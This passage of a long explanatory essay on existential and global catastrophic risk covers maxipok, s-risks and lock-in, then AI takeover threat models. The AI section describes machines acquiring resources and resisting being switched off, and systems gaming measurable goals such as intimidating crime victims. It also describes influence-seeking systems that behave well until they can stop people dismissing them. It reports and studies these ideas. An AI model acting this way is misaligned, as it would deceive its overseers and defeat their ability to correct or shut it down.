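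### "Sexy" and "unsexy" risks

According to Beard and Torres's summary, Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer who also campaigns on population, argues that researchers concentrated on sudden hazards because the field prefers "sexy" risks. These begin abruptly, fall neatly within an established discipline and involve impressive technology, which appeals to people's pride in human ingenuity. "Unsexy" risks build up slowly, cross many disciplines and result from ordinary behaviour such as having children and earning a living. Her examples include soil erosion, overfishing, shortages of fresh water, mass unemployment and unsustainable public debt.

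A super-eruption only partly fits her definition of a "sexy" risk. It is sudden and has its own specialists, but technology doesn't cause it. Her argument applies more to the conditions before an eruption. If people have already eroded their soils and emptied their fisheries, they will have less to fall back on when an eruption makes the harvest fail.

Kuhlemann also rejects the idea that extinction is bad mainly because it would prevent a long and valuable future. She is concerned with the harm to people who are alive when it happens. On her view, if we count only deaths, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity is four-fifths as bad as extinction, whereas for Parfit losing the last 20 per cent could be far worse than losing the first 80. Her view revives the main concern of the scientists who warned about fallout in the 1950s and gives researchers a reason to study disasters that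 would probably leave survivors.

Her most important example, overpopulation, also revives an older worry, which the Ehrlichs raised in 1968. It looks weaker now, because the world's population is growing by less than 1 per cent a year and the United Nations expects it to peak in the 2080s. But soil erosion and water shortages do not depend on endless population growth, so her wider argument can hold without this example.

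### Three layers of defence

In 2020 Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, described a way to compare different kinds of protection. A danger can cause extinction only if people fail to prevent it, fail to contain it, and then fail to survive it. The chance that a given danger causes extinction within, say, a century is therefore

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

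where *c* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe at all, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe goes on to cause extinction.

For a super-eruption, one event in 20,000 years gives a *c* of about 0.5 per cent per century. The other figures are much harder to estimate, but suppose for illustration that *g* is 80 per cent and *e* is 0.1 per cent. Then

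*p* = 0.005 × 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.000004,

or 1 in 250,000. Halving any of the three factors halves *p*, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which one people can halve most often with the money they have. Nobody can reduce *c* in this case, and *g* is difficult because the haze would spread round the world before anyone could contain it. Better food reserves and shelters might halve *e*, from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, which would bring the risk of extinction down to 1 in 500,000. Cutting *g* from 80 to 70 per cent sounds like a bigger achievement but would reduce the risk by only an eighth.

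Other dangers need different defences. Astronomers can find an asteroid early enough for engineers to deflect it, so prevention is worth paying for. An epidemic starts small, and an early response can stop it from becoming global. The cheapest improvements to each layer eventually run out, so anyone with a large enough budget should usually spend on all three layers.

The formula treats each danger separately, but one event can weaken the defences against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, the collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes to Tenerife that they blocked the taxiways, and pilots had to taxi along the runway. Similarly, a regional war might not directly threaten anyone outside the region but might make governments less willing to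 cooperate against a pandemic. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions risk factors, a term that Ord also uses.

### Are the field's values built into its definition?

Cremer and Kemp object to the founding definition as well as to the method. They argue that what they call the techno-utopian approach combines transhumanism, a utilitarianism that maximises total well-being, and a strong form of longtermism. Few people, they say, hold even one of these views. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. They also object that Bostrom's definition counts both a peaceful plateau and extinction in a nuclear war as existential catastrophes.

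Cremer and Kemp argue that Ord's plan is circular. He wants humanity to reach existential security before holding a "long reflection" on what its potential is. They reply that nobody can tell whether that potential is safe without already having some idea of what it consists of. For example, Ord counts the permanent loss of agriculture as a collapse of civilisation, but someone who values freedom or equality more than technology might not think the loss destroys humanity's potential.

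Cremer and Kemp think these disagreements have practical consequences. Bostrom had ruled out permanently giving up advanced technology, and in 2019 he discussed worldwide surveillance, with citizens wearing cameras and microphones, as protection against technologies that one person could use to devastate civilisation. Cremer and Kemp point out that an authoritarian government could abuse such a system. They use the term "response risk" for the harm that protective measures might themselves cause.

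Their remedy is to separate the estimation of risks from the ethics. Some researchers would study how likely extinction and other global catastrophes are, while others would ask how bad extinction is and what kinds of society are worth having. Assemblies of ordinary citizens would then help decide which risks to accept.

Defenders of the founding approach can answer much of this criticism with work that was already in print, since neither Bostrom's argument for leaving the choice to wiser descendants nor most of Ord's reasons depend on utilitarianism. They can also answer the objection that Ord's plan is circular, because people can agree that a large asteroid would destroy most good futures without agreeing on which future is best.

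Cremer and Kemp anticipate that last reply and partly accept it. They agree that most moral views condemn extinction, but think these views soon diverge on outcomes in which people survive. This seems right about a society that stops inventing things, but less so about a permanent, brutal dictatorship, which hardly any moral view would defend.

The proposed separation is harder to carry out than it sounds, because a researcher who estimates the chance that a tenth of humanity will die has already chosen to count deaths rather than, say, lost freedoms. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that risk analysis will always be partly subjective. Separating the questions would make such choices easier to see but would not remove them.

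Their complaint that the founding approach treats every risk as a hazard also needs qualifying. *Defence in Depth* came from Oxford, the home of that approach, and begins by saying that many people think extinction would be worse than the deaths alone because it would cut off humanity's potential. But its proposals include food reserves, shelters and better global governance. A researcher can therefore keep Bostrom's reasons for caring about extinction and still adopt much of the newer method.

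### Back to "global catastrophic risk"

Researchers who do not want to decide what humanity's potential is can study global catastrophic risk instead of existential risk. Bostrom and Ćirković had already used the term as the title of their 2008 collection. Beard and Torres report that many in the third wave used it too, or named the outcome they meant, such as "human extinction" or "civilisation collapse".

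The broader term is no more precise. Suppose a famine after an eruption kills 5 per cent of the world's people and lowers economic output by a fifth for three years before society recovers. Whether this is a global catastrophe depends on the definition. The table includes Bostrom's 2019 standard for the devastation of civilisation, as reported in *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of his paper.

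| Definition | What it requires | Does the famine count? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008 | Serious damage to human well-being worldwide | Yes |
| Cotton-Barratt and others, 2016 | The deaths of about a tenth of humanity, or comparable damage | Probably not |
| Baum and Handoh | Human society crosses a damaging threshold | Only if it caused such a shift |
| Avin and colleagues | Could, in severe cases, kill a significant share of humanity | Probably |
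| Bostrom, 2019 ("civilizational devastation") | At least 15 per cent of people die, or output falls by more than half for over a decade | No |

Specialists have added their own definitions. One group of public health researchers calls a biological disaster globally catastrophic if governments and companies together could not control it, so the definition depends on the ability to respond rather than the number of deaths. The United States' Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 covers threats that could seriously harm human civilisation or destroy critical infrastructure, but it uses "existential risk" only for human extinction, a narrower meaning than any Bostrom gave it.

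The French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern used the word "polycrisis" in the 1990s, and the historian Adam Tooze made it popular in the early 2020s. In 2024 Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues defined a global polycrisis as an entanglement of crises that makes humanity's prospects significantly worse. They distinguish slow stresses, which weaken a system, from sudden triggers, which push it into crisis. In 2022, for example, the pandemic had already strained supply chains and public finances when Russia's invasion of Ukraine sharply raised grain and fuel prices.

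The distinction between stress and trigger closely resembles the one between vulnerability and hazard. The term "polycrisis" adds a focus on how crises cause or worsen one another, usually on a smaller scale than the disasters that catastrophic risk researchers study. Ferguson dismissed the term as "just history happening". The objection is fair when people use it for any period with several problems at once, but Lawrence and colleagues require the problems to be causally connected.

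### Did the new approach replace the old one?

The third wave has replaced very little so far. Liu and colleagues say they have no particular objection to Bostrom's account of the outcomes to avoid, and dispute only the narrow range of paths to those outcomes that researchers had studied. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, still defines existential risk in Bostrom's 2013 words. It also notes that "global catastrophic risk" lacks a single crisp definition, so the term meant to avoid the arguments about "existential risk" has not replaced it.

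Researchers also still use the older method of studying dangers one at a time. To estimate how much an eruption would reduce harvests, they have to trace how its sulphur reduces sunlight and how that affects crops. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* still lists dangers one by one, although its 2026 statement adds the spread of autocracy, which is in effect a risk factor.

Researchers with different values now share several of the tools. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say their scheme and the Cambridge one complement each other. Beard, Holt and colleagues combined several of the new frameworks to study how climate change might contribute to a global catastrophe, including through indirect effects. The ideas have also reached the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, whose *Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries* describes four possible worlds, according to whether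 catastrophic risk is high or low and whether humanity has crossed the planetary boundaries. The United Nations' goals for development and disaster reduction are free from setbacks only in the world with low risk and uncrossed boundaries. A later report from the same office, reviewed in *What could go wrong?*, attributes global risks largely to human choices about infrastructure, politics, weapons and technology.

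The sharing is far from complete. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* observes that researchers on planetary boundaries and researchers on catastrophic risk still tend to ignore each other's work, although Baum and Handoh joined the two subjects in 2014. Nathaniel Cooke wrote a guide to disaster research, including Kuhlemann's distinction, for effective altruists and forecasters because he thought they were overlooking it. Much of the third wave came from one institution, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Avin and several of his co-authors worked there, as did Beard and Kemp, and Liu and colleagues first presented their paper at a conference there. Some of the apparent agreement among these frameworks may therefore reflect conversations between colleagues rather than independent discovery.

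By 2025 some researchers were treating global catastrophic risk as the general category, with extinction, the collapse of society and existential risk as special cases. They used the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough guide to scale rather than a strict threshold. This broader category absorbed at least Bostrom's definition of existential risk, much as his definition had absorbed the older idea of extinction.

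Values are harder to combine. Beard and Torres describe the field's approaches as "complementary" near the start of their history and, at the end, call longtermism and the systems approach "in many ways incompatible". An example shows how both can be true. Suppose that a government can afford one of two programmes. The first lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. The second lowers by 1 in 100 the chance of a famine that would kill 500 million people. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the expected savings are:

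- extinction programme: 8.2 billion / 10,000 = 820,000 lives
- famine programme: 500 million / 100 = 5 million lives

Kuhlemann would choose the famine programme, which saves about six times as many people. A longtermist who also counts the 10¹⁶ future lives that Bostrom thought possible on earth would choose the extinction programme, because it would then be worth a trillion lives. They could disagree even if they used the same models of eruptions, harvests and trade.

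They might agree, however, if the famine would make extinction more likely. If it raised the later chance of extinction by one percentage point, the famine programme would lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, as much as the other programme. The longtermist should then prefer the famine programme too, because it would also make the famine less likely. Cremer and Kemp argue that nobody understands society well enough to separate catastrophes that threaten humanity's long-term future from those that do not. If they are right, a longtermist has reason to worry about many of the same disasters as Kuhlemann.

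A replacement would also require people to give up their earlier views. Torres gave up longtermism, but Beard and Torres mention no general move away from it. In 2020 they thought that a large share of existential risk researchers, perhaps a significant majority, were still effective altruists with longtermist convictions.

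## From avoiding catastrophe to improving the future that survives

Some longtermists agree with Bostrom that the distant future matters most, but doubt that reducing existential risk is always the best way to improve it. A civilisation can avoid every existential catastrophe and still turn out much better or worse than it might have. Nick Beckstead pointed out in 2013 that Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste did not account for this.

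### Trajectory changes

In the thesis, Beckstead argued that the "general trajectory" of our descendants' development matters most. He pictured a trajectory as a set of graphs showing how wealth, knowledge, happiness and other important things change over time. A trajectory change alters where humanity ends up. Curing a child's blindness benefits the child and may also help her country's economy grow very slightly faster, but humanity could still end up in the same place.

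If Thomas Edison had never made a light bulb, someone else would have made one later, so his work mainly made electric light arrive sooner. The men who wrote the United States Constitution could easily have agreed on a different text, and because the one they chose is hard to amend, their choices still affect how the country works.

Bostrom had compared preventing an existential catastrophe with speeding up progress, and found that prevention matters far more. He had not compared prevention with other lasting changes. Suppose that, for the same money, people could either lower the chance of extinction by one in ten million or reform some institution in a way that makes the whole future one millionth better. The reform would do ten times as much good, even though extinction is by far the bigger problem. Beckstead claimed only that Bostrom's argument could not rule out such a reform, not that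 he had measured one.

Beckstead treated preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme kind of trajectory change. *Past and Future Trajectory Changes* uses the term more narrowly, for lasting improvements made by means other than preventing existential catastrophe. Raising the future from 60 to 65 per cent of its potential value would be a trajectory change in this narrower sense, and it falls outside all of Bostrom's 2013 classes because neither future is a catastrophe. A permanent drop to 5 per cent would be a flawed realization, and therefore an existential catastrophe. Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* adds that people might permanently speed up progress, or improve humanity's values before they become fixed for millions of years.

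Bostrom replied to Beckstead that many trajectory changes are already existential catastrophes, since getting permanently stuck in a very poor state is one. He also warned that anyone can make a principle safer by weakening it, until all that remains is "do what is best", which is true but unhelpful. But he conceded, in a passage MacAskill and Assadi quote in *Beyond Existential Risk*, that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and "a less useful tool" if they vary continuously between the two. He suspected that many reasonably good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time.

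### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Extinction would end suffering as well as happiness, so some futures in which humanity survives could be worse than extinction. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines an s-risk as a risk of events that cause suffering on a cosmic scale, large even compared with the suffering people should already expect. It largely credits the term to Brian Tomasik, who wrote about the subject in 2013.

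In *S-risks*, Daniel (2017) explained the idea by extending Bostrom's grid of scope and severity. An s-risk could affect all sentient life in the universe, rather than only humanity and its descendants, and could make lives so bad that it would be better if they had never begun. Daniel therefore called s-risks the worst existential risks. Most of them would count as flawed realizations or subsequent ruination in Bostrom's 2013 scheme. But a galaxy of unfeeling machines and a galaxy of tormented minds could both be flawed realizations, although the second is much worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk objected to Bostrom's 2002 definition because it similarly puts vast suffering in the same category as extinction.

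Some s-risks are not existential risks. Suppose an event created 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. There would be only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, so someone who adds up happiness and suffering would think the future had kept almost all its value. Yet the unhappy beings would outnumber all the people who have ever lived by nearly a hundred trillion to one. Preventing their suffering would be a trajectory change in the narrower sense.

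This suffering could occur without anyone wanting it. People might create sentient machines that cannot report how they feel, or an AI pursuing an unrelated goal might run simulations that contain suffering minds. A group in a conflict might threaten to create suffering to make its rivals give way. Daniel compares these cases to factory farming, which causes great suffering although cruelty is not its purpose. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adds natural processes that nobody controls. The machine examples assume that machines can suffer, which most current theories of mind allow in principle.

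Whether human survival is good on balance depends partly on how much happiness is needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. If the future will contain five times as much happiness as suffering, someone who thinks four units of happiness outweigh one of suffering should welcome it, while someone who requires ten should not. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts his own figure at roughly 4 to 10. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that some prominent effective altruists expected a million times as much happiness as suffering, which it considers far too optimistic.

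John Leslie feared that people who prioritize reducing suffering might want humanity to end. The Center on Long-Term Risk instead urges them to cooperate with those who want humanity to have a long future, and to focus on what could go wrong in it. Ensuring that humanity survives and preventing its future from going wrong often require different work. Disaster shelters make survival more likely but do little to improve what the survivors later build. An AI designed to shut down after a thousand years would hardly protect anyone from extinction, but it could not cause suffering for longer than that.

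### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill focuses mainly on making good futures better. He distinguishes Surviving, the chance that we avoid a future worth roughly nothing, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we do. He measures that value against the best future humanity could feasibly reach.

Suppose that the chance of survival is 80 per cent and that a surviving future would on average achieve 10 per cent of what is possible, which is close to MacAskill's own view. Making survival certain would add

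0.2 × 10 = 2 points.

Making every surviving future as good as possible, while leaving the risk of catastrophe alone, would add

0.8 × 90 = 72 points,

or 36 times as much. The ratio grows if survival is likelier and surviving futures are worse.

| Chance of survival | Average value of a surviving future | Gain from perfecting surviving futures, compared with the gain from ensuring survival |
|---|---|---|
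| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |

These results depend heavily on the estimate of how good surviving futures would be. If they achieved 90 per cent of what is possible, making survival certain would add 18 points, while perfecting the future would add only 8. Nobody can measure this percentage, because nobody knows what the best feasible future looks like.

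The comparison also assumes that people could solve either problem completely. With MacAskill's figures, to match an effort on survival, an effort to improve surviving futures has to solve at least one thirty-sixth as large a share of its problem. MacAskill thinks the best argument against his view is that people may not be able to improve the distant future at all. He therefore says only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

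### The world government that makes things worse

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026) argues directly against maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. They divide the effect of any action into two parts:

impact = (*Px* − *Pb*) × *Kb* + *Px* × (*Kx* − *Kb*)

- *x* is the action, and *b* is a baseline in which the person wastes the same time or money.
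- *Px* and *Pb* are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe with the action and with the baseline.
- *Kx* and *Kb* are the expected values of the future with the action and with the baseline, given that no existential catastrophe occurs.

The scale sets the value of a catastrophe at zero. MacAskill and Assadi call the first part of the sum the existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second part is the trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

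In their main example, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. Governments can form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. If the future without it is worth 100, then *Pb* = 0.99, *Px* = 1, *Kb* = 100 and *Kx* = 95. The two parts are

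- existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1
- trajectory impact: 1 × (95 − 100) = −5

and the total is −4. Anyone following maxipok would form the world government, although it does more harm than good.

The result depends on the risk of extinction. If that risk were 10 per cent instead of 1, the existential impact would be +10 and the total +5, so the government would be worth having. The result depends just as much on the damage lasting for ever. If the damage lasted only a thousand years in a future of a billion years, the loss would shrink from 5 to 0.000005, and maxipok would give the right answer.

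So there are two ways to defend maxipok. One is to show that nearly all surviving futures are equally good, and the other is to show that only an existential catastrophe has permanent effects.

### Are surviving futures nearly all equally good?

MacAskill and Assadi use "Dichotomy" to mean the claim that, whatever people do, the future will almost certainly have either close to no value or close to some very high value. They consider three reasons for believing it.

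Bostrom had suggested that good civilisations tend to become better. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this tendency to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of what is possible might go on to achieve 90 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

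An economic version of this argument assumes that people have selfish wants, which they can largely satisfy, and moral aims, which they can always spend more on. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is

*U* = 100 ln(*x*) + *y*,

where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on moral aims. The next unit spent on themselves adds about 100/*x*, which falls below 1 once *x* passes 100. They will therefore spend about 100 on themselves and the rest on moral aims, which is 90 per cent of a fortune of 1,000 and 99.99 per cent of a fortune of a million. If our descendants are enormously rich, even a weak wish to do good could direct most of their resources.

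MacAskill and Assadi point out that people might have mistaken moral aims and might, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to a god who does not exist. Some selfish wants are also hard to satisfy, such as living as long as possible or, when many people want it, being richer than everyone else.

The second reason is that goodness may have an upper limit. Few of us would give up a utopia of a hundred billion happy people, living in freedom and peace on an unspoilt earth, for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. MacAskill and Assadi accept that this utopia seems to have a significant share of all possible value, although refusing the gamble shows only that it is worth more than a thousandth of the best future.

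For a limit on goodness to support Dichotomy, it has to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it, but high enough that we have not already done so. Badness seems to have no such limit, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Our descendants might reach 10²² star systems. If the happy world is close to the limit of goodness, filling them with suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as that world is good. Even a tiny chance of this would then make human survival bad in expectation. Someone who accepted this view might have reason to want extinction, which is the opposite of what Bostrom intended.

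The third reason is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other. If so, only civilisations that pursue it will achieve much. The evidence is weak and mixed. In one survey, more than half the respondents said that the most intense experience of their lives was at least twice as intense as the second most intense. But each doubling of a stimulus often adds the same amount of sensation, and pleasure may work similarly. MacAskill and Assadi neither accept nor reject the claim about the best use, but they argue that even if it is true, different groups may control different parts of space. If the groups that pursue the best use control 30 per cent of all resources, the future will have about 30 per cent of its possible value. That share of resources could be anything from zero to 100 per cent.

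That argument works best when there are only a few groups. If millions made independent choices, their successes and failures would largely average out, and surviving futures might be quite similar. People could still affect the average, for example by spreading better values before the groups separate.

### Lock-in

Andreas Mogensen, an Oxford philosopher, raised the problem of permanence in an online debate, Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). Extinction is permanent, but later events can easily undo a change in values or institutions. The United States Constitution is less than 250 years old, so its survival cannot show that an institution will last for millions of years.

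MacAskill and Assadi's answer is lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes two ways this could happen. In one, a ruler or government uses artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) to enforce a constitution indefinitely. Human enforcers die or change their minds, but an AGI system could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its goals against earlier versions.

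Settling space could also lead to lock-in. The first group to reach a star system might be able to hold it against much stronger attackers, because stars are far apart and the defenders could threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. The original division of territory might then last for ever, along with each group's values.

If this is right, decisions with modest effects today could become permanent. A dictator who holds power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then have the technology to stay for good. MacAskill and Assadi suggest delaying such decisions or improving the way people make them. Governments could ban the settlement of other star systems for a fixed period, or write treaties that expire unless the parties renew them.

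They consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. In the 2025 debate, MacAskill thought lock-in was "quite a bit more likely" than extinction, while Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in. Neither gave a calculation, and there are no past cases of lock-in to base an estimate on.

Someone who rejects lock-in altogether still has no good reason to follow maxipok. If the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade, the effects of dictatorships will too, and the only thing worth maximising is the chance that a civilisation descended from ours survives. MacAskill and Assadi note that this would not even justify work on preventing an AI takeover, since the AIs would carry on the civilisation.

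In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that longtermists exaggerate the value of preventing a catastrophe because they ignore the dangers that remain afterwards. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20 per cent per century, humanity would survive only 0.8/0.2 = 4 more centuries on average. Better values would then have little time to do good, but so would avoiding one catastrophe, so the objection does not favour maxipok. In the world-government case, a shorter future would shrink the +1 and the −5 in the same proportion.

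### Replies from defenders of maxipok

Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, and one counterexample does not refute a rule of thumb. MacAskill and Assadi test a much stricter version, which says that in the most important decisions, the actions that do the most good must also be among the best at reducing existential risk. They give good reasons to reject this version, but they have not shown that another rule gives better results in practice. They would need to show that before concluding that people should stop using maxipok as a rule of thumb.

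Defenders can also adopt a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most mistakes that become permanent destroy more than 90 per cent of the future's value, so that preventing them already counts as reducing existential risk. The world government would then be a rare exception. MacAskill and Assadi's argument about divided resources counts against this, but it does not show how common such exceptions are.

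Maxipok may also be easier for people to agree on. Rival governments could all promise not to destroy the world, but they would struggle to agree on which values should last for ever. In the 2025 debate Tyler John, a grantmaker who wrote his doctorate partly on trajectory change, described trajectory changes as "longterm power grabs" by people with particular values. He said this description was cynical and oversimplified, but roughly his view. It applies most clearly to attempts to spread one set of values, and much less to efforts to keep decisions temporary or prevent any single group from taking control.

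MacAskill thinks the widespread desire to survive is a reason to work on other things. American agencies typically value reducing the risk of death at about 10 million dollars per life saved. At that rate, reducing the chance that everyone in the country dies by 0.1 percentage points would be worth more than a trillion dollars, so he expects governments to spend heavily once they take such dangers seriously. Few people care as much about how their descendants divide up the stars. Tremlett objected that officials use the 10-million-dollar figure to compare ordinary safety measures, and that it is a poor guide to what a country would pay to avoid extinction.

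In a comment published by Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, a reader argues that if existential risk is especially high in the next few years, it makes sense to reduce that risk first and improve the future later. This is a strong reply, but it fails if lock-in happens in those same years, because the important decisions then can't wait.

### One part of a larger sum

MacAskill and Assadi want to replace maxipok but keep the concept of existential risk. They use Bostrom's 2013 definition, and reducing existential risk is the first part of their formula. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their argument, adds that this work is no less valuable in absolute terms than before. Their proposal therefore makes reducing existential risk part of a broader aim. In practice, this could still resemble replacement if donors with fixed budgets moved money away from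 work on existential risk.

MacAskill and Assadi present this as the latest widening of the subject, from nuclear winter to extinction in general, then to existential risk, and now beyond it. That sequence is too neat, because scientists feared extinction from fallout almost thirty years before anyone had modelled nuclear winter, and Beckstead proposed the latest widening in 2013. Much of what MacAskill and Assadi add is a detailed argument that Bostrom's concept fails to meet his own condition for its being useful.

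Longtermists have not settled how broad their aims should be. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney compare narrower and broader forms of the view without reaching a firm conclusion. MacAskill and Assadi suggest working on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. An existential risk of one in a thousand would qualify, and the first laws on the rights of digital minds might too.

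MacAskill also proposes a goal he calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future without first knowing what that future is. The proposal resembles Bostrom's earlier argument for leaving the choice to wiser descendants, and MacAskill treats the "long reflection" that Ord favours as one possible viatopia. In a viatopia, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain open, and people would think carefully before making major decisions. Existential risk would also have to be very low, so pursuing this goal would still require much of the work that Bostrom called for.

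## Artificial intelligence and the return of slow catastrophe

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler predicting that machines would come to rule the earth. Butler had read Darwin and applied natural selection to steam engines. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he argued that machines develop much faster than animals because people keep and improve the ones that serve them best. He thought that "in the course of ages" we would find ourselves the inferior race.

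Butler expected the machines to treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, rather than attack them, because the machines would still need somebody to build, fuel and repair them. That protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help. The letter is half a joke (a footnote discusses the anatomy of a tobacco pipe), but its ending raises a serious problem. Butler urged his readers to destroy every machine at once, and added that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

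A century later the British mathematician I. J. Good described a much faster change. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits him with the idea later called the technological singularity.

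How explosive the process would be depends on how long each redesign takes. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns will fit into two years. If every redesign takes a year, ten of them take ten years, and people have time to react. Good expected the fast version but was hopeful about it. He opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine soon.

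In 2002 Bostrom shared some of that hope. He listed badly programmed superintelligence as both a "bang" and a "shriek", but he also wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because it could advise governments and shorten the dangerous period before anyone had a defence against nanotechnology. He cited several recent writers on machine intelligence, but neither Good nor Butler.

Sudden takeover became the standard picture over the next dozen years, largely through Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). This picture rests partly on two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that a machine can combine great intelligence with almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence that only wants to make paperclips kills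 everyone, because people might switch it off and because it could make paperclips from the atoms in their bodies.

Neither claim implies that the disaster would be sudden. A sudden disaster would require one system to get far ahead of everyone else before they could respond, and the usual reason for expecting this was Good's intelligence explosion.

### Christiano's two endings

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, thought failure would probably look different. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) begins with the fact that machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at reaching goals that people can measure quickly. For example, it is easier to measure how many crimes people report than how many happen.

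A police department might train an AI system to reduce complaints about crime. If preventing a crime costs 1,000 dollars, intimidating a victim into silence costs 10 dollars, and each removes one complaint, then intimidating victims improves the system's score at a hundredth of the cost. People would notice, forbid this and choose a better measure. Christiano expected such repairs to work until the arrangement became too complicated for people to understand and they had to leave the repairs to other machines with measurable goals.

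Christiano described a gradual failure that he called "going out with a whimper". It would not happen on any particular day. People would be getting richer, experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong, and any country that held back on AI would fall behind.

His other ending is a "bang". Training might produce some systems that seek influence, and these would behave well as long as that gained them more of it. As people handed over more work, society would eventually be unable to recover if many automated systems failed together. A war or a natural disaster might then set off a chain of failures, and the influence-seeking systems would have no more reason to cooperate. The slow ending therefore creates the conditions for the fast one. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the handover to hiring 100 billion employees. Once those employees ran everything, people would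 have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gave the fast and slow routes their academic names, decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive risk is one in which an abrupt, large-scale event would cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In an accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

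She illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Fake video and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, citizens censor themselves, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments cannot coordinate a response because nobody trusts what they hear, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

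The blackout does so much damage because society was already fragile. Suppose that a healthy society has a 99 per cent chance of recovering from any one major shock, and a weakened society has an 80 per cent chance. The chances of recovering from ten such shocks in a row are

- healthy society: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 per cent
- weakened society: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 per cent.

The shocks are the same in both cases. Disaster researchers would call this the distinction between hazard and vulnerability, and here AI is a cause of both. An accumulative catastrophe can therefore end suddenly, since only the weakening has to be slow.

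Kasirzadeh does not want her account to replace the decisive one. She recommends central control of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of regulators who watch particular sectors and share signs that problems are building up.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a route to catastrophe that needs neither a takeover nor a collapse. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but more because these systems cannot work without human labour and thought. Butler had expected a similar dependence to make his machines treat people kindly. If AI removes the need for human labour and thought, Kulveit and colleagues expect the systems to drift away from what people want,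 even if every AI does what its owner asks.

About 60 per cent of American output has long gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper and faster AI gains an advantage over its rivals, so they have to do the same. Wages then make up less of people's income, and what ordinary people want has less effect on what companies produce.

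Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. To see the difference, suppose that 90 units of spending serve human wants and 10 serve the AI sector's own needs, such as computers and power stations. If the first kind grows by 1 per cent a year and the second by 20 per cent, then after thirty years

- spending on human wants: 90 × 1.01³⁰ ≈ 121
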